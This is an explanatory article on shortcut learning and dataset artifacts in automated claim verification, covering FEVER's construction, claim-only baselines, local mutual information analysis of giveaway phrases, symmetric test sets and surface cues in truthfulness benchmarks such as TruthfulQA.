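# Shortcut learning and dataset artifacts in automated fact-checking and claim verification

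## How claim verification works and what counts as a shortcut

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge factual claims against written sources. The program takes a claim and returns one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information (NEI), which means the evidence does not settle the matter. Researchers usually design these systems for journalists, but they now also commonly test them on scientific and climate claims.

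Many claim verification programs get the verdict right while making little use of the evidence. Some rely on the phrasing of the claim. Others use patterns in the evidence that are unrelated to what the claim asserts, or facts the model learned in training. All of these programs can get the same score on a benchmark (a fixed set of labelled claims for comparing systems).

### One claim, two stages

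Most systems first search for evidence, then use a component called the verifier to judge the claim against it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) still describes this retrieve-then-verify design as dominant, although in some newer systems the verifier can trigger more searches when its confidence is low.

The claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA" comes from FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), the dataset behind much of the research on this problem. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) published the dataset with a simple first system, which would process the claim as follows. The search component compares the words of the claim with those of Wikipedia pages, giving rare words more weight, and keeps the five closest pages. It then ranks the sentences on those pages similarly and keeps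 five. To settle the claim, these five must include one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, that identifies the county as the most populous in the country. Human annotators marked these two sentences as the gold evidence. The verifier, a small neural network that matches the words of one text against those of another, receives the claim and the five sentences and should output "supported".

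If the second sentence is not retrieved, the correct verdict on the remaining evidence is NEI. The benchmark's label is still "supported", though, so a verifier that guesses "supported" is scored as correct. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) stress in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* that a whole system's accuracy does not reveal which stage failed. Overall accuracy also hides cases where a stage failed but the final answer was still right.

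### How annotators built FEVER

FEVER contains 185,445 claims, all written by people for the dataset. In the first round, each writer received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and turned it into short claims about a single fact. The writer then altered those claims in up to six ways: rephrasing them, negating them, substituting something similar, substituting something dissimilar, making them more specific, and making them more general. In the guidelines' example, a writer could negate "Barack Obama toured the UK" to get "Obama has never been to the UK before", or make a similar substitution by changing the visit to one to France. Writers were to spend up to about a minute on each altered claim.

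People labelled the claims in a separate round. They knew which page a claim was about but not which sentence it came from. They chose one of the three verdicts and, for "supported" and "refuted", marked the sentences that justified it. When five people labelled the same claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 examples themselves and judged 91.2% of them correct in both label and evidence. The labels are therefore decent, but the wording of the claims is a problem.

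For a writer with a minute to negate a true sentence, the quickest way is to insert "not". In trials by Thorne and colleagues, most annotators had difficulty producing any other kind of negation. The researchers added examples and redesigned the interface to highlight every altered claim containing "not". This probably helped a little, but annotators kept relying on simple negation, partly by using other words. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) lists the word pairs most strongly tied to the "refuted" label in the finished dataset. "Did not" is at the top, and "yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to" are all in the first ten. The paper attributes these phrases to the way annotators altered true claims into false ones.

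Some FEVER claims are oddly worded. One, which Pavlíček and colleagues used in their 2026 tests, is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. Hardly anyone would write that unprompted, but someone told to negate a sentence about what the holiday honours naturally might. Writers of true claims had no such reason to use negation, since they were summarising an encyclopedia, which mostly records what did happen. Negative phrases are therefore concentrated under the label for false claims, and a classifier trained on the data can learn this association without using the evidence. Schuster and colleagues confirmed that a classifier with no access to evidence does far better than chance on FEVER.

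### Label accuracy and strict accuracy

FEVER has two main scores. Label accuracy is the share of claims for which the system gives the right verdict, whatever evidence it found. Strict accuracy, which the FEVER papers call the FEVER score, counts a supported or refuted claim as correct only if the verdict is right and the system also returns at least one complete set of gold evidence. For the Rodney King claim, the system must return both sentences to get credit. NEI claims need no evidence, so the right label is enough.

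The first system reached 50.91% label accuracy and 31.87% strict accuracy, which also requires correct evidence. The verifier received five retrieved sentences with each claim, so 50.91% is not the score of a claim-only classifier, a model that receives only the claim.

The 19 points in between come from claims where the system gave the right label without a complete set of gold evidence. Some of these labels surely came from guessing or shortcuts, because the test set has equal numbers of each label and random guessing gets a third of them right. Others may rest on valid evidence that the annotators missed, since the gold evidence is incomplete. Ordinary annotators found only 72.36% of the evidence that more thorough annotators found with no time limit. Thorne and colleagues also checked 961 of the system's errors by hand, and in 21.85% of them they found evidence that no annotator had marked.

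Retrieval also limits the strict score. On the development set, the five selected sentences contained complete gold evidence for only 44.22% of the claims that needed evidence. With those sentences, even a perfect verifier would have scored only 62.81%.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* that a system answering NEI to every claim gets 33.33% strict accuracy. The first real system, which serves as the baseline, scored lower. The shared task, a public competition held later that year, used different test claims, so the baseline's scores there should not be mixed with its earlier ones. On the shared task claims, the baseline reached 48.84% label accuracy and 27.45% strict accuracy, while the winning team reached 68.21% label accuracy and 64.21% strict accuracy.

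A gap of only four points is reassuring about retrieval, but it does not show that the verifier used the retrieved sentences to choose its label. Strict accuracy only checks that the output contains the right sentences and the right label. A verifier that answers "refuted" whenever "incapable of" appears will pass as long as the search component finds the right sentences.

Newer benchmarks keep the same principle. AVeriTeC uses real claims from fact-checking articles, with evidence from the open web, and counts a verdict only if a language model judges that the system's evidence covers more than half of the facts in the reference evidence. Its 2025 competition limited entrants to openly available models running on a single graphics card, with about a minute per claim. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that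 the best system scored 33.17%.

### Shortcuts and dataset artifacts

A shortcut is an unintended decision rule that works on the benchmark but fails once the pattern it relies on is gone. The term comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who illustrate it with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

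Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. A model that relies on a shortcut can do well on both. Researchers normally split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so a pattern that runs through the training set also appears in the test set. A high test score therefore cannot rule out a shortcut, and researchers need to test the model on data where the pattern no longer holds.

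The pattern itself is called a dataset artifact. It results from how people made the dataset, and it predicts the label without bearing on the task. The artifact is in the data, and a model trained on that data may not learn the corresponding shortcut. An artifact also doesn't make any single example wrong, as Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) note in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The evidence does refute the Labor Day claim, but the mix of examples in the dataset is skewed.

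Gururangan and colleagues studied natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Claim verification is essentially the same task, with evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. For SNLI, a large inference dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of them correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, its accuracy was 52% to 54%.

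The giveaway words for contradiction reflect how the writers produced it. Some are negations, such as "nobody" and "no". Others include "sleeping", which contradicts a caption about any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos were of dogs.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six. The gains were largest where people had written the hypotheses, but automatic construction doesn't guarantee that a dataset is free of shortcuts. On one dataset converted automatically from older annotations, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences.

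Scores like these show that the label can be recovered from half the input, but not that full models recover it that way. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. That seems right, though some of the second group may simply be harder for any reader, and 72.7% is well above chance, so the model was probably also using the premise to some extent. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again trains a hypothesis-only model, using a more modern network.

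### Three ways to be right without using the evidence as intended

In fact-checking, wording cues are the direct counterpart of the hypothesis-only result: "failed to" in the claim, "refuted" as the answer.

Cues can also appear in the evidence. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, tested models on claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes, with Google search snippets as evidence. The models often did best when given only the snippets. A model that doesn't see the claim cannot be verifying it, because it would have to give "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" the same verdict if both came with the same snippets.

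The remaining route is stored knowledge, which is hard to classify. A language model may well have learned in training that Los Angeles County is the most populous county in the United States, and it could then get the Rodney King claim right without evidence. That knowledge holds outside FEVER and is not an artifact of it. Poliak and colleagues make the same distinction for natural language inference. They argue that background knowledge about the world may be a legitimate part of understanding language, while learned statistical irregularities in a dataset are much harder to defend. Whether stored knowledge counts as a fault in a verifier depends on what the verifier is for.

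### "Does this evidence support the claim?" and "Is the claim true?"

FEVER's labels record whether the evidence supports or refutes a claim, whereas a newspaper reader generally wants to know whether the claim is true. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting, and they told labellers not to use their own knowledge. Given only a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, the right label for "Shakira is Canadian" is NEI (not enough info), since a person can hold two citizenships. Researchers now put the same restriction into prompts. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), for example, instructs language models to use only the supplied evidence.

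The two questions have the same answer for most claims, but the answers can differ when the facts change. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until she won in July 2019. A verifier might receive the version of her Wikipedia page from before the win or the one from after it.

| Evidence supplied | Verdict the evidence warrants | Verifier that goes by "failed to" | Verifier that goes by knowledge from 2018 |
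|---|---|---|---|
| Page from before the win | Supported | Refuted | Supported |
| Page from after the win | Refuted | Refuted | Supported |

The faulty verifier that relies on wording is right only on the later page, and the one that relies on memory is right only on the earlier page. A benchmark with just one of these pages would give full marks to one of the faulty verifiers, so it needs both pages to expose both.

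If the question is whether the claim is true today, the middle columns matter much less, because the claim is false whichever page the verifier receives. A model that reads the old page but answers "refuted" from newer knowledge is right that the claim is false, but its answer doesn't follow from the page. FEVER has the same problem because its claims are based on a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. In one example from the guidelines, India shares a land border with the world's most populous country, meaning China. India has since overtaken China, so a model with up-to-date knowledge could reject the claim and be marked wrong.

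*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) argues that a verifier should rely on the evidence it is given rather than on what it absorbed in training, because sources change. The paper applies this even to invented evidence. A model that accepts the claim "Tom Hanks was honored by a president" should reverse its verdict when given a made-up passage that contradicts it. This is a fair test of whether a verifier uses its evidence, but the reversal is a mistake for someone who wants to know whether a president actually honored Hanks.

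## Testing whether a claim's wording gives away the verdict

Researchers look for wording cues in a fact-checking dataset by repeating the hypothesis-only test with claims. They train a classifier on claims and their labels alone, then measure how often it gives the right verdict on new claims.

### How to run the test

A claim-only score is hard to interpret without the majority-label baseline, the accuracy of giving every claim the most common label in the test data. Label proportions in the training data may be quite different. In FEVER, researchers use the development set for testing because the organisers keep the test labels secret. That set has 6,666 claims for each of the three labels, whereas 55% of the training claims are labelled "supported". Always answering "supported" would therefore score 55% on the training claims but 33.3% on the development set.

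The researcher should also train the same model on the claims with their evidence, to see how much the evidence adds. If the two models differ in design, a gap between their scores may only show that one is the stronger classifier.

The split between training and test claims also matters, because claims written from the same passage share names and facts, and a model trained on one has an advantage on the others. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a successor to FEVER that takes evidence from Wikipedia's tables as well as its sentences. The dataset's claim writers produced three claims from each passage or table, and all three went into the same part of the split.

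### The result on FEVER

Schuster and colleagues ran the test with BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large amount of text. Given only the claims, it scored 61.7% on the development set, against the baseline of 33.3%. The original FEVER system, which did receive evidence, scored 52.1% on the same three-label task. NSMN, the leading system from the 2018 shared task, scored 69.7%, only eight points above the claim-only model.

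The small gap of eight points is a poor measure of how much the evidence helps, because NSMN and BERT have different designs. NSMN's score is also close to what the winning team got in the competition with retrieved evidence, so failed searches probably lowered it.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) gives a fairer comparison because it tests the same model, RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), with and without evidence. RoBERTa scored 61.50% on FEVER with claims alone and 88.93% with claims and evidence, so evidence raised its score by about 27 points.

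The model may have gained some of those points easily. NEI claims have no gold evidence, so Thorne and Vlachos paired them with random sentences from the Wikipedia page closest to each claim. A model can probably learn to recognise a sentence that has little to do with the claim. When they dropped the NEI claims, RoBERTa's claim-only score rose to 79.09% and its score with evidence rose to 92.24%, so evidence added 13 points. The baseline for this version is 50% if supported and refuted claims are equally common, as they are in the development set.

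### Wording or stored knowledge

BERT may have got some claims right because it had retained facts from its pretraining text, which included Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims. To separate knowledge from wording, Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with InferSent, an older sentence classifier that takes in each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. One version started with GloVe embeddings, which come from statistics on which words occur together in a very large body of text. These contain some knowledge of the world. For instance, the embeddings for "Paris" and "France" are related from the start. The other version started with random numbers.

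The random version, which began with no knowledge, scored 54.1%, 20.8 points above the baseline. The GloVe version scored 57.3%, only 3.2 points higher. Schuster and colleagues conjecture that world knowledge is not the main reason claim-only classifiers succeed.

For InferSent that seems right, although neither number is a pure measure. The random version could have learned facts from the training claims, which would help if the same people and places appeared again in the development set. Some don't, including "wyatt earp", "will ferrell" and "tim rice", which are among the ten word pairs most strongly associated with NEI in training. The GloVe gain may not come entirely from knowledge, because embeddings also place words of similar meaning close together, which could help a model treat "declined to" like "refused to".

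The control is less conclusive for BERT, which scored 7.6 points higher than the random version of InferSent. BERT could have gained those points by remembering facts or by handling phrasing better, and the experiment can't separate the two. Still, the random version got most of BERT's 28-point lead over the baseline without any prior knowledge. The argument would be much weaker for a current large language model, which has far more stored knowledge. When researchers have such models judge claims without evidence, they are usually measuring that knowledge.

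### Finding the phrases with local mutual information

A high claim-only score doesn't reveal which words are responsible. Schuster and colleagues looked for them by ranking bigrams, or two-word phrases, by local mutual information (LMI). For a phrase *w* and a label *l*,

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

All of these probabilities come from counting:

- p(w, l) is the number of times the phrase occurs in claims with that label, divided by the number of occurrences of all phrases in the dataset.
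- p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's own occurrences that fall under the label.
- p(l) is the share of all phrase occurrences that fall under the label.

If a phrase is no more typical of the label than phrases in general, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The more strongly the phrase is associated with the label, the larger the logarithm. Multiplying by p(w, l) gives more weight to phrases that occur often.

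Without that weight, rare phrases would fill the top of the list. As an example, an invented dataset has 100,000 bigram occurrences, 25,000 of them in refuted claims, so p(l) is 0.25 for "refuted". The logarithms are natural.

| Invented phrase count | Occurrences | In refuted claims | Share refuted | Log of ratio | LMI (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 9,305 |
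| "purple submarine" | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 69 |
| "in the" | 6,000 | 1,800 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 3,282 |

"Purple submarine" has the highest possible share, but it occurs only five times, perhaps because one writer was fond of it, so a classifier that learned it would gain almost nothing. The LMI of "did not" is about 134 times higher. The last row shows a weakness of LMI. "In the" hardly favours refuted claims, but it is so common that its LMI is also far higher than that of "purple submarine". A high LMI is therefore worth checking against the plain share before treating the phrase as a giveaway.

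In the real data, these are some of the ten bigrams with the highest LMI for "refuted":

| FEVER bigram | LMI in training (millionths) | Share refuted, training | Share refuted, development |
|---|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 1,478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| "yet to" | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| "refused to" | 638 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| "to be" | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

About 20% of FEVER's training claims are refuted, so a claim containing "did not" is roughly four times as likely to be refuted as the average claim. "To be", like "in the" in the invented example, is common but less strongly associated with one verdict.

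The cues also carry over to the development set; otherwise they could not raise a test score. Refuted claims make up a third of that set, a larger share than in the training set, which explains part of the rise in the last column. Schuster and colleagues also correlated the shares in the training and development sets. The correlation was between 0.5 and 0.8 for the 50 to 100 phrases most skewed towards "refuted" or "supported", and it dropped off at around the 400th phrase.

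Cues for the other labels are weaker. The top bigram for "supported" is "united states", with an LMI of 271, less than a fifth of the value for "did not". "Least one" and "person who" are more predictive, since 90% of their training occurrences are in supported claims. They may come from the instruction to make claims more general, because a vague statement is easy to support. For NEI, the top bigram is "worked with", and only 40% of its occurrences are in claims with that label.

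Schuster and colleagues searched the development set for the 1,000 top-ranked training bigrams for each label. They estimate that 34.3% of refuted claims, 32.8% of supported claims and 16.2% of NEI claims contain a bigram that points to the right label. A classifier that got all of those claims right and guessed on the rest would score about 52%, well below BERT's 61.7%. BERT must also be using single words, longer patterns or stored facts, so removing the listed bigrams would probably not reduce its accuracy to chance.

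### Other fact-checking datasets

Researchers have since built datasets with these cues in mind. During the annotation of FEVEROUS, Aly and colleagues used a measure related to LMI to track associations between words and verdicts, and found no strong ones. The claims are also more complex than FEVER's, averaging 25 words and punctuation marks compared with about 9. For one claim in each set of three, the writer had to combine information from several sentences or, where possible, several table cells. The researchers assigned the verdicts for these claims in advance so that half would be supported and half refuted. When writers could choose the verdict, they strongly preferred to write supported claims.

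The claims in AmbiFC come from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine, as Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) describe in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, an early account of the dataset. Crowd workers turned each question into a statement and kept as many of its words as possible. For example, "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became the claim that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. The workers did not have to invent false claims, so they had less opportunity to use "not".

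Thorne and Vlachos also ran their comparison on two datasets of real claims. Liar-Plus contains political statements with PolitiFact's ratings, and MultiFC pairs claims from many fact-checking sites with snippets from web searches. The figures below are percentages, and the last column gives the same model's score with the evidence or other text that accompanies the claim.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Claim only | With second text | Source |
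|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, BERT | 33.3 | 61.7 | not reported | Schuster and colleagues |
| FEVER, RoBERTa | 33.3 | 61.5 | 88.9 | Thorne and Vlachos |
| FEVER without NEI | 50.0 | 79.1 | 92.2 | Thorne and Vlachos |
| MultiFC | not reported | 46.0 | 44.8 | Thorne and Vlachos |
| Liar-Plus, all ratings | not reported | 28.7 | 20.5 | Thorne and Vlachos |
| Liar-Plus, true or false | not reported | 72.6 | 70.5 | Thorne and Vlachos |
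| FEVEROUS | 56 | 58 | not reported | Aly and colleagues |
| AmbiFC | 60.5 | 62.2 | not reported | Thorne, Glockner and colleagues |
| AmbiFC without neutral cases | 68.6 | 71.7 | not reported | Thorne, Glockner and colleagues |

The claim-only BERT removes 43% of the baseline's errors on FEVER but only about 5% on FEVEROUS and 4% on AmbiFC. Its raw scores on the three datasets are nearly the same, so without the baselines the datasets would look equally flawed.

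The low results also call for caution, because accuracy may hide cues for the rarer labels. Only 5% of FEVEROUS claims are NEI, and more than half are supported, so a model trained on such data can do well by answering "supported" whenever it is unsure. Macro-F1, which counts each label equally, would be a better check.

In AmbiFC, the pairing of claims with evidence also lowers the claim-only score. Annotators judged each claim against five or six sections of a Wikipedia page, and the verdict could change between sections. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is right for the United Kingdom and wrong for the United States. In total, 15% of claims have both supporting and refuting sections. A claim-only classifier must give a claim the same verdict for every section, so it will get some of these pairs wrong whatever the wording. The version without neutral cases is probably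 a better measure of cues in the wording, and the gain there is three points.

Thorne, Glockner and colleagues also found that the four most common bigrams in the original questions, "the same", "is the", "is a" and "there is", cover a quarter of the data and have high local mutual information (LMI) only because they are so frequent. The labels of claims containing them are close to evenly mixed. Phrases that do favor one label, such as "is possible" and "can get", account for less than 2% of the dataset.

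The MultiFC and Liar-Plus scores are hard to interpret because Thorne and Vlachos don't report majority baselines for them. They say only that a classifier should get 33% if claims carry no information about the labels. That figure can't be right for the version of Liar-Plus that keeps all the ratings, because PolitiFact's scale has six steps and even the claim-only model scores below 33%. On the true-or-false version, a score of 72.6% would be well above chance if the labels were balanced, but barely above the majority baseline if 70% of the claims had the same label.

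Even without baselines, the last column shows that RoBERTa did worse on both MultiFC and Liar-Plus when it received the second text. Thorne and Vlachos explain that this text doesn't serve as evidence in the way FEVER's sentences do, and that FEVER is the only one of the three datasets that requires evidence to reach the verdict. A high score on MultiFC or Liar-Plus therefore only weakly supports the conclusion that a model verifies claims.

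### Why real claims have cues too

The claims in MultiFC and Liar-Plus were not written to fill a quota of false statements, so their cues must have another origin. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the cues to political viewpoints. If fact-checkers rate many statements from one political camp as false, that camp's favourite topics and slogans will predict the label. How fact-checkers choose claims may add to the effect, since they are more likely to check a true statement if it sounds surprising.

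Usmanova and colleagues found that models given only the claim, without evidence, beat random guessing on datasets of real claims. The margin in macro-F1 was 13.7 points on AVeriTeC, 15.0 on ClimateFEVER and 26.7 on ClimateCheck. On SciFact, where experts wrote the claims, it was 6.5 points. Using real claims therefore doesn't stop wording from giving away the verdict, and careful writing can keep the problem fairly small.

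Thorne and Vlachos consider the bias in FEVER the more problematic kind. Annotators' habits, such as writing "incapable of" to negate a sentence, have no counterpart outside the dataset. Patterns in political claims do exist in the world, and a system that sorts incoming claims for human fact-checkers might reasonably use them to decide what to check first. But they are a bad basis for a verdict, because a politician who is usually wrong is sometimes right, and the topics associated with false claims change from one election to the next.

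### Surface cues in truthfulness benchmarks

Such cues also affect benchmarks for large language models. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues audited TruthfulQA and 13 other benchmarks in *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026). TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and its current version pairs each question with one true and one false answer. The audit covers 790 such pairs.

The researchers deliberately used a much weaker classifier than BERT. It receives six numbers about an answer: how many negation words it contains, whether it opens with a negation, how often it hedges with words like "probably", how many words it has, their average length, and how much its vocabulary varies. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate whether the answer is true. It has no access to the question or the answer's meaning. The researchers split the pairs into five parts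 and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other four, always keeping the two answers of a pair together.

This classifier was right 68.9% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Its AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, was 0.715, compared with 0.5 for chance. Most of the signal came from negation, and without the two negation features the AUC fell to 0.592. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and none of the false ones.

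TruthfulQA's questions invite a popular error, so the true answer is often a denial. Negation is therefore associated with truth, the opposite of FEVER, and a model that learned from FEVER to associate "not" with falsehood would do badly on TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often the natural way to correct a misconception, but argue that negation shouldn't reveal so much about the correct answer in a general test of truthfulness.

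On some of the other benchmarks, the wording gave away the verdict more clearly. The AUC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with made-up ones, almost entirely because the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. It was only 0.578 on FEVER and 0.550 on VitaminC, the dataset published with *Get Your Vitamin C!*.

A low score from a simple classifier rules out only the cues that its features can express. On FEVER, the audit's six features separated supported from refuted claims with 54.8% accuracy, while RoBERTa reached 79.1% from the claims alone. The gap may be partly because the audit's list of negation words includes "not" and "never" but lacks "failed", "refused" and "unable".

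Namjoo and colleagues then tested whether stronger classifiers would learn the cues. They had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negation, hedging and length typical of true answers in TruthfulQA, and the true answer is a short, plain assertion. For each of nine existing language models, they trained a logistic regression on TruthfulQA, using the model's internal representations as input. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer in only 26.7% of the new pairs, far below chance, but in 63.4% of another 131 pairs written without regard to style. The six-feature classifier got all the reversed pairs wrong.

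To repair the benchmark, the researchers repeatedly removed the pair that contributed most to the cues, then put back pairs that did no harm. They kept 476 pairs, on which the six-feature classifier scores 52.2%. After training on these pairs, the Llama-based classifier's score on the reversed set rose to 45.0%, which is still below chance, so some of the cues probably remained.

The classifiers in these experiments were trained on TruthfulQA's own answers, so the results don't show that a language model answering its questions uses the same cues. The ranking of 14 open models on the cleaned set correlates at 0.915 with their ranking on the full set. For random subsets the same size as the cleaned set, the correlation averages 0.961 and falls below 0.915 in 8% of cases, so the cues don't seem to have had much influence on how these models ranked.

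### A cue that a model could use

As with the hypothesis-only results, a high claim-only score doesn't show that a verifier that is given evidence relies on the same cues. The verifier may have learned to compare the claim with the evidence instead.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tests whether models ignore the first sentence in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs built from photo captions. RoBERTa scored 70% when given only the second sentence and 91% when given both. The researchers then picked examples that had been labelled correctly by either a RoBERTa given only the second sentence or a simple word-counting model, since these were the most likely to contain cues. They rewrote the first sentence of each example to change the correct label, but kept the second. For "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert",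 they moved the scene in the first sentence from a green field to the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

A model that relied only on the second sentence would keep its old answer and fail. RoBERTa averaged 73% over the 300 edited SNLI examples. It scored highest, at 90%, on contradictions that had been changed to entailments, and lowest, at 42%, on neutral examples that had been changed to entailments. It was clearly using the first sentence, though the drop from 91% suggests that the cues still influenced its answers. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score on partial input shows only that a model given the full input might be ignoring the rest.

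A low score from a claim-only classifier doesn't guarantee that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Some shortcuts depend on both the claim and the evidence, such as answering "supported" whenever the two share most of their words. The classifier can't detect these because it isn't given the evidence.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment to more tasks and datasets, and to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Its results were more mixed. Depending on the task and the data, models trained on the full input may still rely on cues in one part of it.

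## Testing whether the verdict follows a change in the evidence

A verifier that uses its evidence should change its verdict when the evidence changes in a way that matters to the claim. A claim-only score can't show whether a verifier does this. To test full verifiers on FEVER, Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set in which every claim appears once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence.

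### Four pairs from one

The researchers started from claim-evidence pairs in FEVER. In one, the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" is labelled "refuted" because the evidence is "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons". They wrote a second pair by hand, with the same label but the opposite facts. Its claim is that Johnson played for the Lakers, and its evidence is that he played for the Giants and no other team. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more, both labelled "supported".

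| Claim | With "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons" | With "He played for the Giants and no other team" |
|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" | Refuted (original pair) | Supported |
| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" | Supported | Refuted |

A claim-only classifier that chooses between these two verdicts gets exactly half of the pairs right. The two pairs in each row share a claim, so the classifier must give them the same verdict, but their labels are opposite, so exactly one is correct. This holds whether the classifier relies on "did not" or on memorized facts about Johnson's career. The same argument applies to the columns, so an evidence-only classifier also scores 50%.

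Background knowledge can still help a verifier that reads the evidence. In another pair, the evidence is that a man was born in Havana and never left the country, and the claim is that he stayed in Cuba his whole life. The verifier has to know that Havana is in Cuba to connect the evidence to the claim.

### A ceiling for models that never compare the two texts

A model can use both the claim and the evidence without comparing them. For example, it might score the claim for how true it sounds, score the evidence for how affirmative it sounds, and add the two scores. Such a model can get at most three of the four pairs right. This bound is derived here, not in the paper by Schuster and colleagues.

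Call the claims in the table c₁ and c₂, from top to bottom, and the evidence sentences e₁ and e₂, from left to right. The model computes f(c) + g(e) and answers "supported" if the sum is above zero and "refuted" otherwise. To get all four pairs right, it would need

f(c₁) + g(e₁) ≤ 0 and f(c₂) + g(e₂) ≤ 0

f(c₁) + g(e₂) > 0 and f(c₂) + g(e₁) > 0

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives f(c₁) + f(c₂) + g(e₁) + g(e₂) ≤ 0. Adding the two in the second line gives the same sum > 0. Both can't be true, so at least one pair is misclassified. If the original pair is supported, the signs are reversed and the argument still works.

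An additive model can get three of the four verdicts right. With f(c₁) = −1, f(c₂) = 1, g(e₁) = 0 and g(e₂) = 2, it fails only on c₂ with e₂. A model could therefore score 75% on a symmetric test set without comparing the claim with the evidence. A stricter score would count a group as correct only if all four verdicts are right. Claim-only and additive models would then get zero, and random guessing between the two verdicts would get 6.25%.

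### Results on the new pairs

Schuster and colleagues tested three verifiers trained on FEVER. ESIM is a neural network for comparing two sentences, NSMN is a variant of ESIM with extra features, and BERT is the pretrained model from the claim-only test. The figures are percentages, and the FEVER column covers only supported and refuted claims.

| Verifier | FEVER development set | Symmetric test set, new pairs | Drop |
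|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | 23.1 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 | 24.9 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 27.9 |

The paper's introduction presents the 58.7% as NSMN's accuracy on the symmetric test set, which contains 956 pairs. But the lower figures leave out the original pairs. The paper's results table labels them "generated", as do Schuster, Shah and colleagues on the dataset's download page. Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, list the same 58.3% for BERT with a count of 717 pairs. That count matches the generated pairs alone, since the set adds three generated pairs to each of 239 originals, which makes 717 generated pairs and 956 in total.

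Leaving out the original pairs changes the baseline, because the 50% proof needs all four pairs. In the remaining three, the new claim appears twice with opposite labels, so a claim-only classifier gets exactly one of those two right. The original claim appears once with its label reversed, so the classifier gets that pair right only if it got the original pair wrong. If it gets a share k of the original pairs right, it scores (2 − k)/3 on the new ones. Thorne and Vlachos's claim-only RoBERTa scored 79.1% on FEVER without NEI claims. If it did equally well on the original pairs, it would score about 40% on the new ones.

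One published result is close to this prediction. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trained a very small BERT as a deliberately weak model that would pick up shortcuts. The model scored 69.4% on the development set, from which the formula predicts a symmetric score of 43.5%. Its actual symmetric score was 43.1%. The match may be partly luck, since this model did receive the evidence and the originals are not a random sample of FEVER.

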